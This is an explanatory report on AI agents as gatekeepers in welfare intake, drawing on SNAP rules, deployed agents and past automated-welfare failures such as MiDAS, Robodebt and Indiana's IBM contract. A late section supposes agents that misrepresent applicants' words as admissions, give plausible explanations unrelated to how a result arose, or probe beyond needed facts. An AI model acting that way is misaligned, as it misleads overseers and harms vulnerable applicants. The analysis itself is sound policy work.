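# AI agents as gatekeepers to essential services and the limits of what they may ask

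## What do AI agents do when people apply for public services?

An AI agent is software that runs on a language model, talks with people and takes actions, such as looking up a record or filling in a form. Welfare offices, health insurers and government websites have started to use agents as the first point of contact, to answer questions, record changes of address, follow up on missing documents and book appointments. Much of this work is intake, the first stage of a service, where a person applies, answers questions and provides evidence. The agency, hospital or contractor that puts an agent into use is its deployer.

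An applicant for a public service usually has nowhere else to go. Someone who finds a bank's questions intrusive can try another bank, but a family that needs food aid has only one agency to deal with and must answer its questions. A gatekeeper is anyone or anything a person must get past to receive a service, so an AI agent can be one without deciding anything.

### One application from first contact to decision

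The federal government publishes the steps of the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the food-aid scheme of the United States, in detail, which makes them easy to follow. States run the programme, and the Food and Nutrition Service, a branch of the Department of Agriculture that became the Food and Nutrition Administration in June 2026, oversees them. The steps below come mostly from its *State SNAP Interview Toolkit* (2023).

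The process starts with informing people that the programme exists, roughly who qualifies and how to apply. An application needs only a name, an address and a signature to be valid, and filing it starts a 30-day clock, or a 7-day clock for households that qualify for expedited service.

Next, a state worker must interview someone from the household, by telephone or in person. The worker asks who lives in the home and who buys and cooks food together, then asks about each member's income, costs and savings, and about facts that trigger special rules, such as student status, immigration status or fitness for work. The worker uses the answers to apply eligibility rules, the conditions in law or policy that determine whether a person gets a service and how much. Verification means checking the applicant's statements against documents or databases, such as a payslip or payroll records, or by calling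 someone such as the landlord.

Before the decision, a person or a program may review the file and recommend an outcome or flag a doubt. *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* (Blake, 2026) reports that Michigan's MiCARA system combines AI with fixed rules to look for errors before a worker decides whether to approve a case, and that it carried out 17,500 such reviews within three months. Michigan has not disclosed how often the system flags a case wrongly.

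Software can act at any of these steps, and how close it comes to the decision is a misleading measure of its risk. In SNAP, for example, a state cannot approve an application before interviewing the household. If the household misses its interview and does not respond to the state's notice, the state must deny the application on the thirtieth day, even if nobody has compared the household's income with the limit. Whoever controls the collection of answers can therefore determine whether the state ever assesses the household's eligibility.

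Applicants already lose benefits when they don't complete an interview, even with no AI agent involved. Code for America's *Think Big, Start Small* lists failure to complete the required interview as one consistent reason for denials in Los Angeles County. *SNAP cuts in Arizona tied to missed DES phone interviews* (Sanchez, 2026) links a steep fall in the number of recipients to missed interviews and dropped calls at the state agency. Even applicants who complete the interview can wait a long time. *Glendale mom waits weeks for SNAP benefits* (Williams, 2026) describes an Arizona mother who applied in June, sat through two interviews, went to the ombudsman's office and two months later had no decision. A voice agent that drops calls or misunderstands an accent would cause the same denials and delays.

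An AI agent might have trouble applying one safeguard in the federal rules. A state may deny an application at once if the household refuses to cooperate, but failing to turn up does not count as refusing, and if there is any doubt, the state must not treat the household as having refused. A human worker can usually tell whether someone is refusing, has a bad phone line, or is too frightened to answer. A deployer would have to make sure that its agent can do the same, or that it never decides whether someone has refused.

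### Three terms and one example

Suppose a woman applies for food aid, and the amount she will get depends on her rent. The agency could accept a letter from her landlord, or it could demand three months of bank statements, which also show her pharmacy, her church donations and the friends she sends money to. Under the principle of data minimisation, a service may collect only the personal data necessary for a stated purpose, so the letter is enough. Similarly, the interview rules for SNAP, the US food aid program, allow the worker to consider only factors that affect SNAP, and a family that skips the Medicaid questions on a joint application must not lose food aid for doing so.

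Administrative burden is the time, effort and stress it takes to learn about, apply for and keep a service, such as the two phone calls and an afternoon a person might spend getting a letter. Low-income families left $228 billion in assistance unclaimed in 2022, which Digital Government Hub's *AI Agents for Streamlining Safety Net Applications* links to complex and slow application processes.

If she then misses the interview because her shift changed, and her case closes on day 30, she has had a procedural denial, which is the refusal or loss of a service because of missing paperwork or answers, without a finding that the person is ineligible. An agent can reduce one of these quantities while increasing another. For example, an agent that gets her rent from a record saves her the afternoon, but it may also retrieve much more information than the rent.

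### How an agent differs from a form

An AI agent writes its next question based on the applicant's last answer, so two applicants with the same circumstances may face different questions, and no complete list exists for outsiders to read. Everyone who fills in a paper form gets the same questions, and anyone can read them in advance and object to one. A web form can branch, but a person wrote each branch beforehand.

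The federal toolkit shows roughly how a good interviewer uses that freedom. If a household's monthly costs exceed its income, the worker should ask whether it has another source of money, such as a relative, that it left off the form. The toolkit also recommends open questions, such as "What is your current living situation?" instead of "Are you currently homeless?" A language model can follow both instructions, but open questions draw out more information than the rule requires. An applicant may mention a violent partner or a cousin without papers, which she would not have written on a form, and an agent can pursue either subject for as long as she stays on the line. Human interviewers can do this too, but they have less time because other applicants are waiting.

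An agent can also query records during a conversation and store people's answers. GOV.UK Chat, the British government's question-answering assistant, uses earlier messages as context for new ones until the user clears them, according to *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025). Stored answers spare people from repeating themselves, but they also make secondary use easier, meaning the use of an answer for a purpose other than the one the service collected it for.

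### What the SNAP systems may do

*Use of Advanced Automation in SNAP* (February 2025), a federal memo from the Food and Nutrition Service, is the best official list of automated intake in SNAP. Most of its entries describe systems in use that handle phone calls, online chats or periodic reports, which are short forms that households use to confirm or update their circumstances between renewals.

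| State | What the system does | Where a state worker takes over |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona | A voice agent routes calls and takes periodic reports, asking the form's questions and turning spoken answers into text | The memo names no hand-over point |
| Georgia | Voice and chat agents give case status and accept changes of household members and address, in several languages | The agent flags the case; a worker reviews it and makes updates that need judgement |
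| Kentucky | A virtual agent processes periodic reports that show no change, records answers and a spoken signature, and reminds callers of documents due | Any change or gap in the report creates a task for a worker |
| Illinois | A rule-based bot processes periodic reports that show no change | Any change or gap creates a task for a worker |
| Texas | A rule-based bot checks cases against death records and triggers a notice of adverse action for one-person households that the records list as deceased | The bot acts alone on a perfect match |

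In Kentucky, a caller who reports no changes can finish the transaction without a human seeing it, while a caller who mentions a new job is transferred to a worker. Georgia's virtual agents collect more private information, since callers reporting a change in their household tell the agent who has moved in or out. Neither state's virtual agents decide how a change affects the benefit.

The Food and Nutrition Service did not specify in the memo which of these virtual agents run on language models. Arizona's could be a scripted telephone menu with speech recognition, which could not improvise and so would be more predictable than an AI agent. The memo also contains no error rates or user numbers, so it is good evidence of what states are allowed to do but little evidence of how well the systems work. To use any AI outside the memo's list of acknowledged systems, a state must first obtain federal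 approval and explain, among other things, the expected effects on access and privacy and how it will audit the technology.

### The merit-staff rule

The hand-over points reflect a staffing law. Under the Food and Nutrition Act, states must use merit-system employees, meaning civil servants hired on ability under fixed personnel rules, to certify households for SNAP. The Food and Nutrition Service's *Use of Nonmerit Personnel in SNAP Administration* (2024) lists the tasks that only these employees may do: interviewing, determining eligibility, handling appeals and complaints about specific cases, and acting on reported changes that could affect benefits. The agency says it is cautious because, when states used private contractors for certification, cases passed through too many hands and many of the contractors' staff knew too little about the programme, which harmed both the federal government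 and applicants.

If the agency approves, contractors may still screen people for likely eligibility (but must tell them they may apply whatever the result), walk them through the form, enter their answers, record changes and help get missing documents, for example in a three-way call with the landlord. The law tightly restricts who may make the decision and conduct the formal interview, but it leaves much of the remaining information collection open to others, and applications can fail at that stage too.

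The line between work for merit staff and work for contractors was drawn with human contractors in mind, and it fits software badly. Ho, Martin and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluation as Due Process* that federal policies require merit staff to determine benefits but also require states to outsource technology, which leaves states unsure what happens when the technology starts to make part of the decision. They also argue that chatbots blur the boundary between general guidance, which anyone may give, and advice on a particular claim, which by convention is left to civil servants.

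The rule that a state employee must conduct the interview may be loosening. In 2008 the Food and Nutrition Service took the position that the law requires this, and that a state could depart from it only in a demonstration project that evaluated payment accuracy, access and customer service. In *Merit Personnel and Waivers* (2026), a memo of 14 May, the agency invites states to propose such projects with non-merit personnel for certification actions, while it reviews how newer and more permissive federal staffing guidance fits with the Act. The memo doesn't mention AI, and whether the agency would accept software as "non-merit personnel" is an open question, but a state that wants an AI interviewer could now ask by proposing a project.

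### Agents outside the SNAP list

A Californian health plan offers a clearer case of a language-model agent in use. Kern Family Health Care serves members of Medi-Cal, California's version of Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Its voice agent, "Angelica", phones members when their cover is due for renewal, talks them through the process in more than 30 languages and books appointments with human staff, according to KFF Health News' *AI Is Being Used to Boost Medicaid Enrollment, but Not Without Concerns*. Only county officials determine eligibility. The agent had made more than 800,000 calls by August 2026. It can also read enrollee data and sends texts and emails, according to California Health Care Foundation's *How AI-Powered Outreach Is Helping Californians Keep Their Medi-Cal Coverage*.

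The plan credits the software with lifting renewals from 38% to 96% in the first year, but the 38% may not be a fair baseline. Kern Family's chief executive told KFF Health News that about 80% of enrolments had renewed automatically under pandemic rules, and that this share fell by half, to about 40%, when the rules lapsed. The 38% may therefore count only automatic renewals, or reflect an unusually bad period. There was also no comparison group. The renewal rate was still high in April 2026, at 94.9%, and the calls plausibly helped, since one member had put her renewal packet aside until Angelica rang.

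In Riverside County, also in California, an AI agent helps caseworkers with benefit applications. Route Fifty's *How an AI agent can help caseworkers maintain the ‘human relationship’* (2025) describes the pilot, run by the county's children's commission, the public benefit corporation Nava and the non-profit Amplifi. Frontline staff there spent about half their time navigating applications. The agent reads databases and benefit portals on its own, fills in application forms, flags missing information and prepares the forms for approval. Early feedback from social workers was positive, according to Route Fifty's *Open-source AI assistant shows promise for California caseworkers’ service delivery* (2026), but the feedback doesn't measure the agent's accuracy.

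The British government has moved from using AI to answer questions towards using it to carry out tasks. GOV.UK Chat answers questions from published government guidance and cannot see personal records. Its two public pilots drew more than 10,000 users, and the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that its accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest tests to 90%, by the team's own scoring. The developers enabled it to ask clarifying questions because some people's questions were too vague. The Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) announced its official launch in the GOV.UK app in May. The app then had 563,000 registered users, who could leave the chat switched off, according to Trendall's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (2026).

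Some pilot users wanted an adviser who could look at their own case, which the service could not offer. Handing users over to departmental staff remains a longer-term plan. This matters little while Chat only gives information, because people can still phone. It would matter a good deal if a later version became the normal way to access services and the option to apply or appeal through a person did not grow alongside it. Computer Weekly noted that the app also needs a fairly recent phone, with Android 10 the minimum for Android users.

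In a separate pilot, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is building an assistant with the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology to guide people through government processes, starting with job seekers. It will direct people to services that suit their circumstances and keep context between visits. Users will control what it stores and can opt out. The government's roadmap for the *GOV.UK app* describes a first pilot, from March 2026, that helped 16 to 24 year olds explore careers, and an aim of "completing tasks for you". Neither British system decides what people are entitled to.

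### Do agents conduct the interviews yet?

None of the systems on the federal SNAP list conducts the certification interview. Riverside comes closest to using AI in benefit interviews. The attraction, according to *Elevating Empathy Over Bureaucracy With AI Agents* (Queram, 2025), is that an agent can use one interview to apply for several benefits, so families in crisis need not repeat a painful story. But that interview has to cover every programme's questions, including those of programmes the family might never have applied to. New Hampshire is working with Google's Gemini model to streamline how people submit information at the start of an unemployment claim, according to Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs*.

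*AI interviews rolling out for some federal government hires, sources say* (Jacobs, 2026) reported in September that the US government was about to use AI to interview some job applicants. Unlike a food-aid applicant, an unsuccessful job candidate can apply elsewhere, but the report shows that the federal government has no general objection to AI asking the questions.

### Why agencies are adopting them now

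Public agencies were short of staff before they began using AI agents. During the pandemic, Ho and colleagues write, claims at state unemployment agencies rose to as much as 33 times the normal volume. One state estimated that it needed at least three times its staff but got 42% more. SNAP had no comparable surge in applications, yet all but four states missed the federal 95% benchmark for timely processing in 2023, according to the *SNAP Merit Staff Preserve Program Integrity Fact Sheet* from FRAC, an advocacy group that defends merit staffing. Ho and colleagues cite figures showing that nearly half of SNAP denials that year were improper or came without adequate notice, so the human process that agents are joining was already failing many people. Filling staff shortages with people can also cost more than using AI agents. Kern Family spent about $370,000 on its AI agent, Angelica, and estimated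 that staff to make the same calls would have cost $2.4 million.

More frequent checks add to the workload. President Trump's 2025 tax and spending law brings work-requirement paperwork to Medicaid nationally from 2027 and makes many members renew twice a year instead of once. SNAP workers also face more interviews. Oregon had excused households from the renewal interview if they had no earned income and every member was over 60 or an adult with a disability. The Oregon Eligibility Partnership told staff in *SNAP NED Interview Waiver Ending* that this exemption would end, with no exceptions, for renewals filed from 1 June 2026.

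The same law ends full federal funding of SNAP benefits for most states with a payment error rate of at least 6%. Those states will eventually pay 5, 10 or 15% of the cost, depending on their rate. The national rate in fiscal year 2025 was 10.62%. On those figures, 35 states could have to pay, according to a Brookings analysis that Blake cites. Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Congressional Delay of SNAP Cost Shift Urgently Needed to Protect Food Assistance* points out the oddity that Congress gave states with particularly high error rates up to two extra years before they must pay. States are spending millions on AI that scans applications for errors before benefits go out. Marketplace's *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026) calls the systems untested.

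The error rate that sets a state's bill counts overpayments and underpayments but not eligible people whom the state wrongly turns away. The government measures those wrongful denials separately. A state can therefore lower its bill by asking for more proof, and the rate does not count applicants who give up halfway.

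## How have automated welfare systems harmed people through what they asked?

From the mid-2000s, governments automated intake by replacing caseworkers with web forms, call centres, data-matching programs and scoring formulas. Several of these systems took money or care away from thousands of people who were entitled to it. None of them was an AI agent, but they are a useful guide to what happens to people who cannot answer the questions, because a state can have an agent ask those questions while keeping the same deadlines and penalties. They are no guide to how well a language model conducts an interview.

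### Indiana: a missing document counted as a refusal

In December 2006 Indiana signed a ten-year, $1.3 billion contract with IBM to run intake for SNAP, Medicaid and Temporary Assistance for Needy Families (TANF), which pays cash to poor families with children. State officials kept the final decision on eligibility. About 1,500 of the welfare agency's 2,200 employees moved to IBM's call centres. *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs* (Wu and Meyer, 2023) reconstructs what followed, partly from court documents and partly from Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality* (2018).

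Families had to list every source of income and every expense, and send documents to prove them. IBM worked only from scanned records, so people had to find and resend documents that the local office already held on paper. Under the old system, one caseworker had guided a family through the whole process. Under the new one, operators picked tasks from a computerised queue, and callers spoke to someone new each time. Tens of thousands of calls went unanswered. In December 2007 about 11,000 documents were unprocessed, and by early 2009 nearly 283,000 had been lost.

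One missing document was enough for a denial. Staff often assumed that a mistake was the client's fault and treated it as a refusal to cooperate, although the SNAP rules distinguish between refusing and failing to do something. The denial notices never identified the mistake, so people did not know what to correct. Some call-centre workers who had fallen behind recommended denials early to improve their timeliness figures. According to Indiana's later lawsuit against IBM, a woman who missed her renewal interview because she was in hospital with terminal cancer lost her benefits, even though she phoned the call centre to explain.

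The rollout reached 59 of Indiana's 92 counties before the state halted it in January 2009, which allowed Wu and Meyer to compare counties with and without the new system. They linked the state's records on nearly 3 million recipients to tax data, and checked that enrolment in the two groups had moved in parallel before the rollout. A year after the change, enrolment was down 15% in SNAP, 24% in TANF and 4% in Medicaid. Medicaid enrolment in the affected counties was still 2% lower six years after the rollout, long after the state had ended the contract.

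New enrolments fell by similar amounts in all three programmes, which differed mainly in how many people they lost at renewal. TANF families had to renew every six months and report every change of income in between. SNAP households renewed every six to twelve months, and Medicaid members typically once a year. Programmes that required more frequent renewal lost more people, which is a bad sign for the many Medicaid members who will soon have to renew twice a year. The people who dropped out at renewal were also needier, with lower incomes, less education and more disability. The phones, staffing and document handling all changed at once, so the estimates cannot separate the effect of the questions from that of a badly run office.

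In *Perdue v. Gargano* (2012), the Indiana Supreme Court ruled that the denial notices violated due process because they did not explain the denials well enough. It still allowed the state to deny SNAP to applicants who fail to cooperate. In 2016 it held that IBM had materially breached its contract.

### Michigan: silence treated as fraud

Michigan's unemployment agency went further and used a computer system, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), to accuse people of fraud. MiDAS compared claimants' reports with their employers' reports. Employers reported wages quarterly, but claimants filed weekly, so the agency spread each quarter's wages evenly across its thirteen weeks. Suppose a man earns $6,000 in the first six weeks of a quarter, loses his job and claims benefits for the other seven. Averaging assigns him earnings of about $460 in every week, including the seven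 in which he truthfully reported none.

After a mismatch, MiDAS sent a multiple-choice questionnaire to the claimant's online account. One question was whether the claimant had intentionally given false information to get benefits. Claimants had ten days to respond, and if they did not, the system found them guilty of fraud, according to the federal appeals court in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a suit by claimants against the system's contractors and state officials. Many people had stopped claiming benefits long before and had no reason to check their accounts. MiDAS also reopened old files, some dating back to 2007, according to Government Technology.

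People accused of fraud had 30 days to contest the finding. If they missed the deadline, the state could take up to four times the disputed amount from their wages or tax refunds. Michigan's Auditor General found that many had never received a notification (Michigan Public, 2016). Appeal judges upheld only 8% of the findings, but only 4,955 of the roughly 67,700 fraud cases from the period that the state later examined went through an appeal.

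The error rate usually quoted for MiDAS is 93%, as reported in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). It covers the first 22,427 cases that the state re-examined, out of about 53,600, according to the Associated Press (2017). The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency published the full count in August 2017, in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). By then it had reviewed 62,784 cases in which people had paid or owed a fraud penalty and had not appealed.

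| How the agency reached the fraud finding | Cases | Share reversed on review |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Started by computer, then passed to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The agency began refunding more than $20.8 million. In most of the reversed cases, the person had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended to cheat. MiDAS therefore often correctly identified overpayments but got the reason wrong, and the questionnaire's only purpose was to establish that reason.

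Investigators handled the cases in the second row and still got nearly half of them wrong, which suggests that human reviewers can't be relied on to catch a machine's errors. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's interim report, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), traced 72% of the reversals up to then to the averaging of quarterly wages, a practice that the US Department of Labor had since disallowed. The investigators had started from the same averaged figure as the computer.

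The agency stopped issuing fully automatic fraud findings in August 2015. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court allowed claimants to sue the state for damages, and the state settled for $20 million. The share of Michigan's jobless people who qualify for benefits fell from 40% to 27% by 2019, according to Bridge Michigan. But the state had tightened its eligibility rules two years before it adopted MiDAS, so the software explains at most part of the fall.

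### Australia: disproving a debt with old payslips

Australia made the same averaging error on a larger scale in a scheme that became known as Robodebt. From 2015 the Department of Human Services, which paid benefits under the name Centrelink, compared the annual income people had declared for tax with the income they had reported to Centrelink every fortnight. Where the totals differed, the department sent current and former recipients letters directing them to a website. There they could confirm the annual figure or correct it with payslips or bank statements, sometimes from more than five years earlier.

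If someone did not reply or could not find their payslips, the software divided their annual income into 26 equal parts and calculated a debt, often adding a 10% recovery fee. Anyone with casual or seasonal work was likely to appear to owe money. For example, a student who worked all summer and claimed support in term time would seem to have earned wages all year. Before Robodebt, officials who found a mismatch would usually ask the employer for the dates. The scheme saved money by leaving that work to the letter's recipient. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found in 2017 that the department had also left its dedicated helpline number off the first letters.

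The department raised about A$1.76 billion in unlawful debts against some 433,000 people. In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that averaged income could not prove a debt, and it later agreed to refund or cancel the debts. A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported in July 2023 and called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging might not be consistent with the law. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay victims a further A$475 million.

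### The Netherlands: a small omission and a full repayment

The Dutch tax authority pays parents a childcare allowance in advance and checks afterwards whether they were entitled to it. Parents had to show a contract with a registered childcare provider, the hours used, and proof that they had paid their own share of the cost. If a signature was missing, or a parent could not account for a few hundred euros of their share, the authority often reclaimed the whole year's allowance. A family could owe tens of thousands of euros as a result. Some parents, whom officials called deliberately or grossly negligent, could not get an ordinary repayment plan.

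Software played a smaller part in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal than in the Michigan and Australian cases. A risk model selected which applications officials should check, but Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reported that officials received a high score without the reasons for it. They therefore asked parents for evidence without knowing what was suspicious, and the parents could hardly guess. Parents could lose the whole benefit over a small gap because of the tax authority's strict reading of the law, not because of the software. The country's highest administrative court accepted that reading for years, until October 2019.

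*Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), a Dutch parliamentary committee's report of December 2020, found that the authorities had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law. It blamed ministers, parliament and the courts as well as the tax office. The government resigned the following month. Early estimates were of about 26,000 affected parents, and the state has since recognised more than 40,000.

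### Arkansas: answers that nobody could trace to a result

Unlike people in the four cases above, who lost out because they did not supply an answer or a document, people in Arkansas answered everything. The state's Medicaid programme pays for carers who help disabled people at home with washing, eating and getting out of bed. Until 2016 a nurse visited and judged how many hours of care a person needed. After that, the nurse asked more than 200 questions, and a formula used about 60 of the answers to place the person in one of about two dozen groups, each with a fixed number of hours.

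Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours of care a week to 32, although her condition had not improved. When people like her asked why, the nurses could only tell them that the computer had done it. Legal Aid of Arkansas sued on behalf of several of them and found that state officials could not explain how the software turned answers into hours of care, either. The lawsuits also exposed mistakes in the software, including one that left cerebral palsy out of the calculation. A state judge struck the system down in 2018 because Arkansas had not given the public proper notice of the change.

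An explanation would have helped people check for mistakes. A person who knows that one answer, such as how much help she needs with eating, moved her into a lower group can check whether the nurse recorded it correctly. Without an explanation, she can only say that the total is wrong.

### Proof of work in Arkansas and Nebraska

Work requirements in Medicaid are the clearest current evidence that a demand for proof can exclude people on its own. Arkansas introduced one in June 2018. Adults aged 30 to 49 had to report 80 hours a month of work or a similar activity, or show that they were exempt. At first they could report only through a website that closed from 9 p.m. to 7 a.m. every night. Anyone who missed the requirement for three months in a year lost coverage until the next year.

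About 18,000 people lost their coverage, and employment did not rise, according to the Harvard analysis that CBS News cites. More than half of those who lost coverage reported delaying medical care, and more than six in ten delaying medication because of the cost. The Harvard researchers, led by Benjamin Sommers, estimated in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2019 that over 95% of the people targeted already met the requirement or qualified for an exemption. A third of the people targeted had heard nothing about the requirement. A federal court struck the policy down in 2019.

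Nebraska designed its version with more care. It was the first state to enforce the work requirement in President Trump's 2025 tax and spending law, starting on 1 May 2026 for new applicants and 1 July for existing members. The state checks databases first, and KFF Health News' *Trump’s Medicaid Work Mandate Debuting in Nebraska to Much Dismay* reported that it expected this to settle about 72% of cases without action from the member. Anyone whose case the databases cannot settle should get a notice and 30 days to send proof, according to PBS's *As states face stricter Medicaid work requirements, Nebraska is an early test*.

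By the end of August, at least 1,090 people had lost coverage or failed to get it because of Nebraska's Medicaid work requirement, according to the Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Nebraska Releases First Data on Medicaid Work Reporting Requirement* (2026). The figure could be much higher, since the state turned away another 4,434 applicants for "any other reason" and has not explained what that covers. Of 533 members whom Nebraska refused to renew, 43 lost coverage for not meeting the requirement itself, and the other 490 (92%) had not provided information that the state requested, according to Inquisitr's *CMS lets states delay Medicaid coverage losses over work rule* (2026).

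A spokesperson for Nebraska's health department told NPR's *Nebraska rushed Medicaid work rules* (2026) that the rollout "has been very successful", citing the 93% of existing members who kept their coverage and the 86% of affected applicants who met the requirement or qualified for an exclusion. Nearly all of those who didn't get through were denied for procedural reasons, and nobody knows how many of them were eligible because the state closed their cases without finding out.

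The database check also helps people with earnings more than others, because state databases record income best. Of 2,449 members who renewed because they were working or doing something equivalent, 97% met an income threshold of $580 a month. The databases hold much less evidence about volunteers or people too ill to work. Eli McCreary of Omaha, a 64-year-old recently diagnosed with kidney cancer, told NPR that a hospital informed him he no longer had Medicaid. When he phoned a call centre, a representative told him he had not met his work requirement. He cancelled a CT scan. Nebraska's governor had announced months earlier that the state would not add staff to carry out the policy.

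Georgia has required proof of work in a smaller Medicaid programme. It rejected about 60% of applicants, often over paperwork problems such as a missing birth certificate or driving licence, according to a state think tank cited by CBS News.

On 13 November 2026, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) let states wait until July 2027 before dropping or rejecting anyone solely for not meeting the requirement, which still begins on 1 January 2027. *It's the Paperwork, Not the Work, Causing Enrollees To Lose Medicaid* (Galewitz, 2026) reports that more than three dozen states have until 11 December to decide. CMS also urged states to use the data they already hold before asking for more, and to tell people what the state has verified and what is still missing, which Indiana's notices had left out.

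States that delay the Medicaid work requirement must still ask the questions. Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *States Can Use Temporary Reprieve to Reduce Harm From Medicaid Work Requirement* warns that people who get a notice about work may wrongly assume they no longer qualify and give up on applying or renewing. Counts of denials would not include these people.

### The agencies' case for checking

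Agencies have good reasons to ask for proof besides the coming bill for SNAP payment errors. The Foundation for Government Accountability's *Michigan's Unemployment System Is Broken—But Can Be Fixed* puts improper payments at more than 30% of Michigan's unemployment spending before the pandemic, the highest rate in the country. The state recovered less than 15% of that money. The foundation campaigns for stricter eligibility checks, but the low recovery rate is still a good reason to check before paying.

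Burdens can also screen out people who need help less. Wu and Meyer found some of this in Indiana, where the people the new system deterred at the first application were better off on average. The Congressional Budget Office expects the Medicaid work requirement to reduce federal spending by $317 billion by 2034 and leave 5.3 million more people uninsured.

Agencies have concluded more from these figures than the figures support. Only some improper payments are fraud. Others are officials' mistakes, underpayments or the result of late forms. Indiana's governor described the old system as "plagued by high error rates, fraud, wasted dollars", but its SNAP error rates in 2007 were only slightly above the national average and below those of neighbouring Ohio and Michigan. In the best-known fraud case of the time, a caseworker colluded with members of a church to steal $62,000, and stricter demands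 on honest applicants would have done little to stop it. Michigan had a real overpayment problem, and MiDAS found many overpayments, but a letter asking for the money back would have dealt with most of them.

A state that needs to reduce errors therefore has to work out which answers change the outcome of a case, and collect those well. Deciding what happens to a person who doesn't answer is a separate problem.

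### What the cases have in common

The agencies asked questions that many people had no way to answer. Australians needed payslips from employers that had closed or forgotten them. Applicants in Indiana had to correct mistakes that their notices did not identify. Michigan asked people whether they had lied before telling them what discrepancy it had found.

Officials then took silence as guilt, or as agreement with whatever the computer had worked out. But people may not reply because they have moved, are in hospital or no longer use the account, or the office may have lost their letter. None of these has any bearing on whether they qualify. In Michigan, the agency could have tested its assumption at little cost by phoning a few hundred people who had not responded. The reversal rates suggest it would have found that many had done nothing wrong.

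The burden of proof also moved from the agency to the applicant. An agency can reasonably ask an applicant for facts that only she knows, such as who lives in her home, but it is much less reasonable to ask her for facts that someone else holds. When Michigan's agency reviewed its cases in 2017, it dropped the averaged figures unless the employer could supply weekly wages, and it remarked that employers were often hard to persuade. Even with its legal powers, the agency struggled to get the records it had expected laid-off workers to produce within ten days.

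Finally, most of the systems had a phone line of some kind, but the person who answered could not do anything about a decision. McCreary reached a representative and the Arkansas patients met with a nurse, but the representative and the nurse could only repeat the result. A human channel, meaning a way to apply or appeal through a person, protects applicants only if that person can see the reason for a decision and change it.

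Together, these faults did more damage than any one of them would have alone. A badly worded question does little harm if the agency follows up a missing answer with a phone call. In Michigan, a missing answer led to a penalty of four times the disputed amount, which people could escape only through an appeal that most did not know they could make.

### What an AI agent could fix, and what it could repeat

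An agent could have answered Indiana's unanswered calls. It can tell a caller at midnight which document is missing, accept a photograph of it and confirm receipt. It could offer a deaf applicant a text conversation instead of a telephone interview. In Michigan, an agent that asked "when in the quarter did you work?" would have cleared up the averaging problem in one exchange, if the agency had let the answer change the result.

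Talking to claimants does not fix a wrong rule. Michigan's investigators could talk to claimants, yet the agency still had to reverse 44% of the findings those investigators handled. If an agent politely collects explanations but then passes the case to a program that uses the averaged figure anyway, only the tone has changed. Similarly, if a dropped call or unfinished chat starts a deadline, the agent will produce procedural denials faster than a call centre does.

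AI agents would add new risks. MiDAS offered fixed answers to its question about intent, so people could later see what the choices had been. An agent would ask in its own words, and software may summarise a nervous claimant's reply, such as "I suppose I should have checked", as an admission. Long conversations also contain more small contradictions than short forms do, and a system that checks for discrepancies will find them. Unlike the Arkansas nurses, who had to leave people without an explanation, an agent would probably give one, but language models can give a plausible reason unrelated to how the result came about, and people would then appeal on the wrong grounds.

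Speed makes these harms worse, because a state can switch on an AI agent for every applicant on the same day. Indiana introduced its system in three waves over seven months, starting with rural counties, and failures in the first waves helped persuade officials to stop before Indianapolis. Michigan took nearly two years to end automatic fraud findings and two more to finish reviewing them. By then, the people wrongly accused had lost wages and tax refunds.

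## How much information does an eligibility decision need?

An application form has to work for every applicant, so it asks each one for facts that matter only for others. Since 2011, computer scientists in France have studied how much of this information a service could do without. Anciaux, Nguyen and Vazirgiannis call their approach Minimum Exposure. They write the eligibility rules in a form that a computer can check, then search for the fewest facts about a person that still lead to the correct decision. Those facts are the person's minimum data set. A service that asks for more, or fetches more from records, is over-collecting.

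### The smallest set of facts

The first step is to write the rule as a list of alternatives. Each alternative is a set of conditions that must all hold, and a person qualifies by meeting any one alternative. The researchers' example is a tax reduction with three alternatives:

- income under $30,000 and age below 25
- income under $10,000, at any age
- two or more dependants

A conventional form would ask everyone for their income, age and number of dependants. The first applicant in the example is 21, earns $25,000 and has one dependant. She meets only the first alternative, so her minimum data set is her income and age. The second is 35, earns $40,000 and has two dependants. He meets only the third, so the office can approve him on his number of dependants alone.

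A form that asked only for income and age would wrongly turn away the second applicant, and one that asked only about dependants would wrongly turn away the first. A form that asked for all three would collect more information than necessary from both. Nobody can write a fixed form that asks every applicant only the questions needed, because the office would have to know the answers before choosing the questions.

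Official guidance usually addresses whether a form needs a question, not whether a particular applicant needs to answer it. The California Office of Data and Innovation tells state departments to consider, before they collect an item, whether they need it for their goal and will use it. Income, age and dependants all pass this test because each decides the outcome for some applicants. The test would remove useless questions from the form, but the office could still ask the 35-year-old about his pay.

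The facts can also be less exact. The 21-year-old has to show that she earns less than $30,000, not that she earns exactly $25,000. *Data Minimisation* (2016), a theoretical paper, describes programs that strip out unneeded input. They group values that always lead to the same result and pass on one value from each group. In one example, two incidents and three incidents lead to the same result, so the program reports two in both cases.

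Refusing someone can take more facts than approving them. The office can approve an applicant who meets any one of the three alternatives, but to refuse, it has to rule out all three. A 35-year-old with an income of $20,000 and one dependant is too old for the first alternative, earns too much for the second and has too few dependants for the third, so the office needs every fact on the form to refuse correctly.

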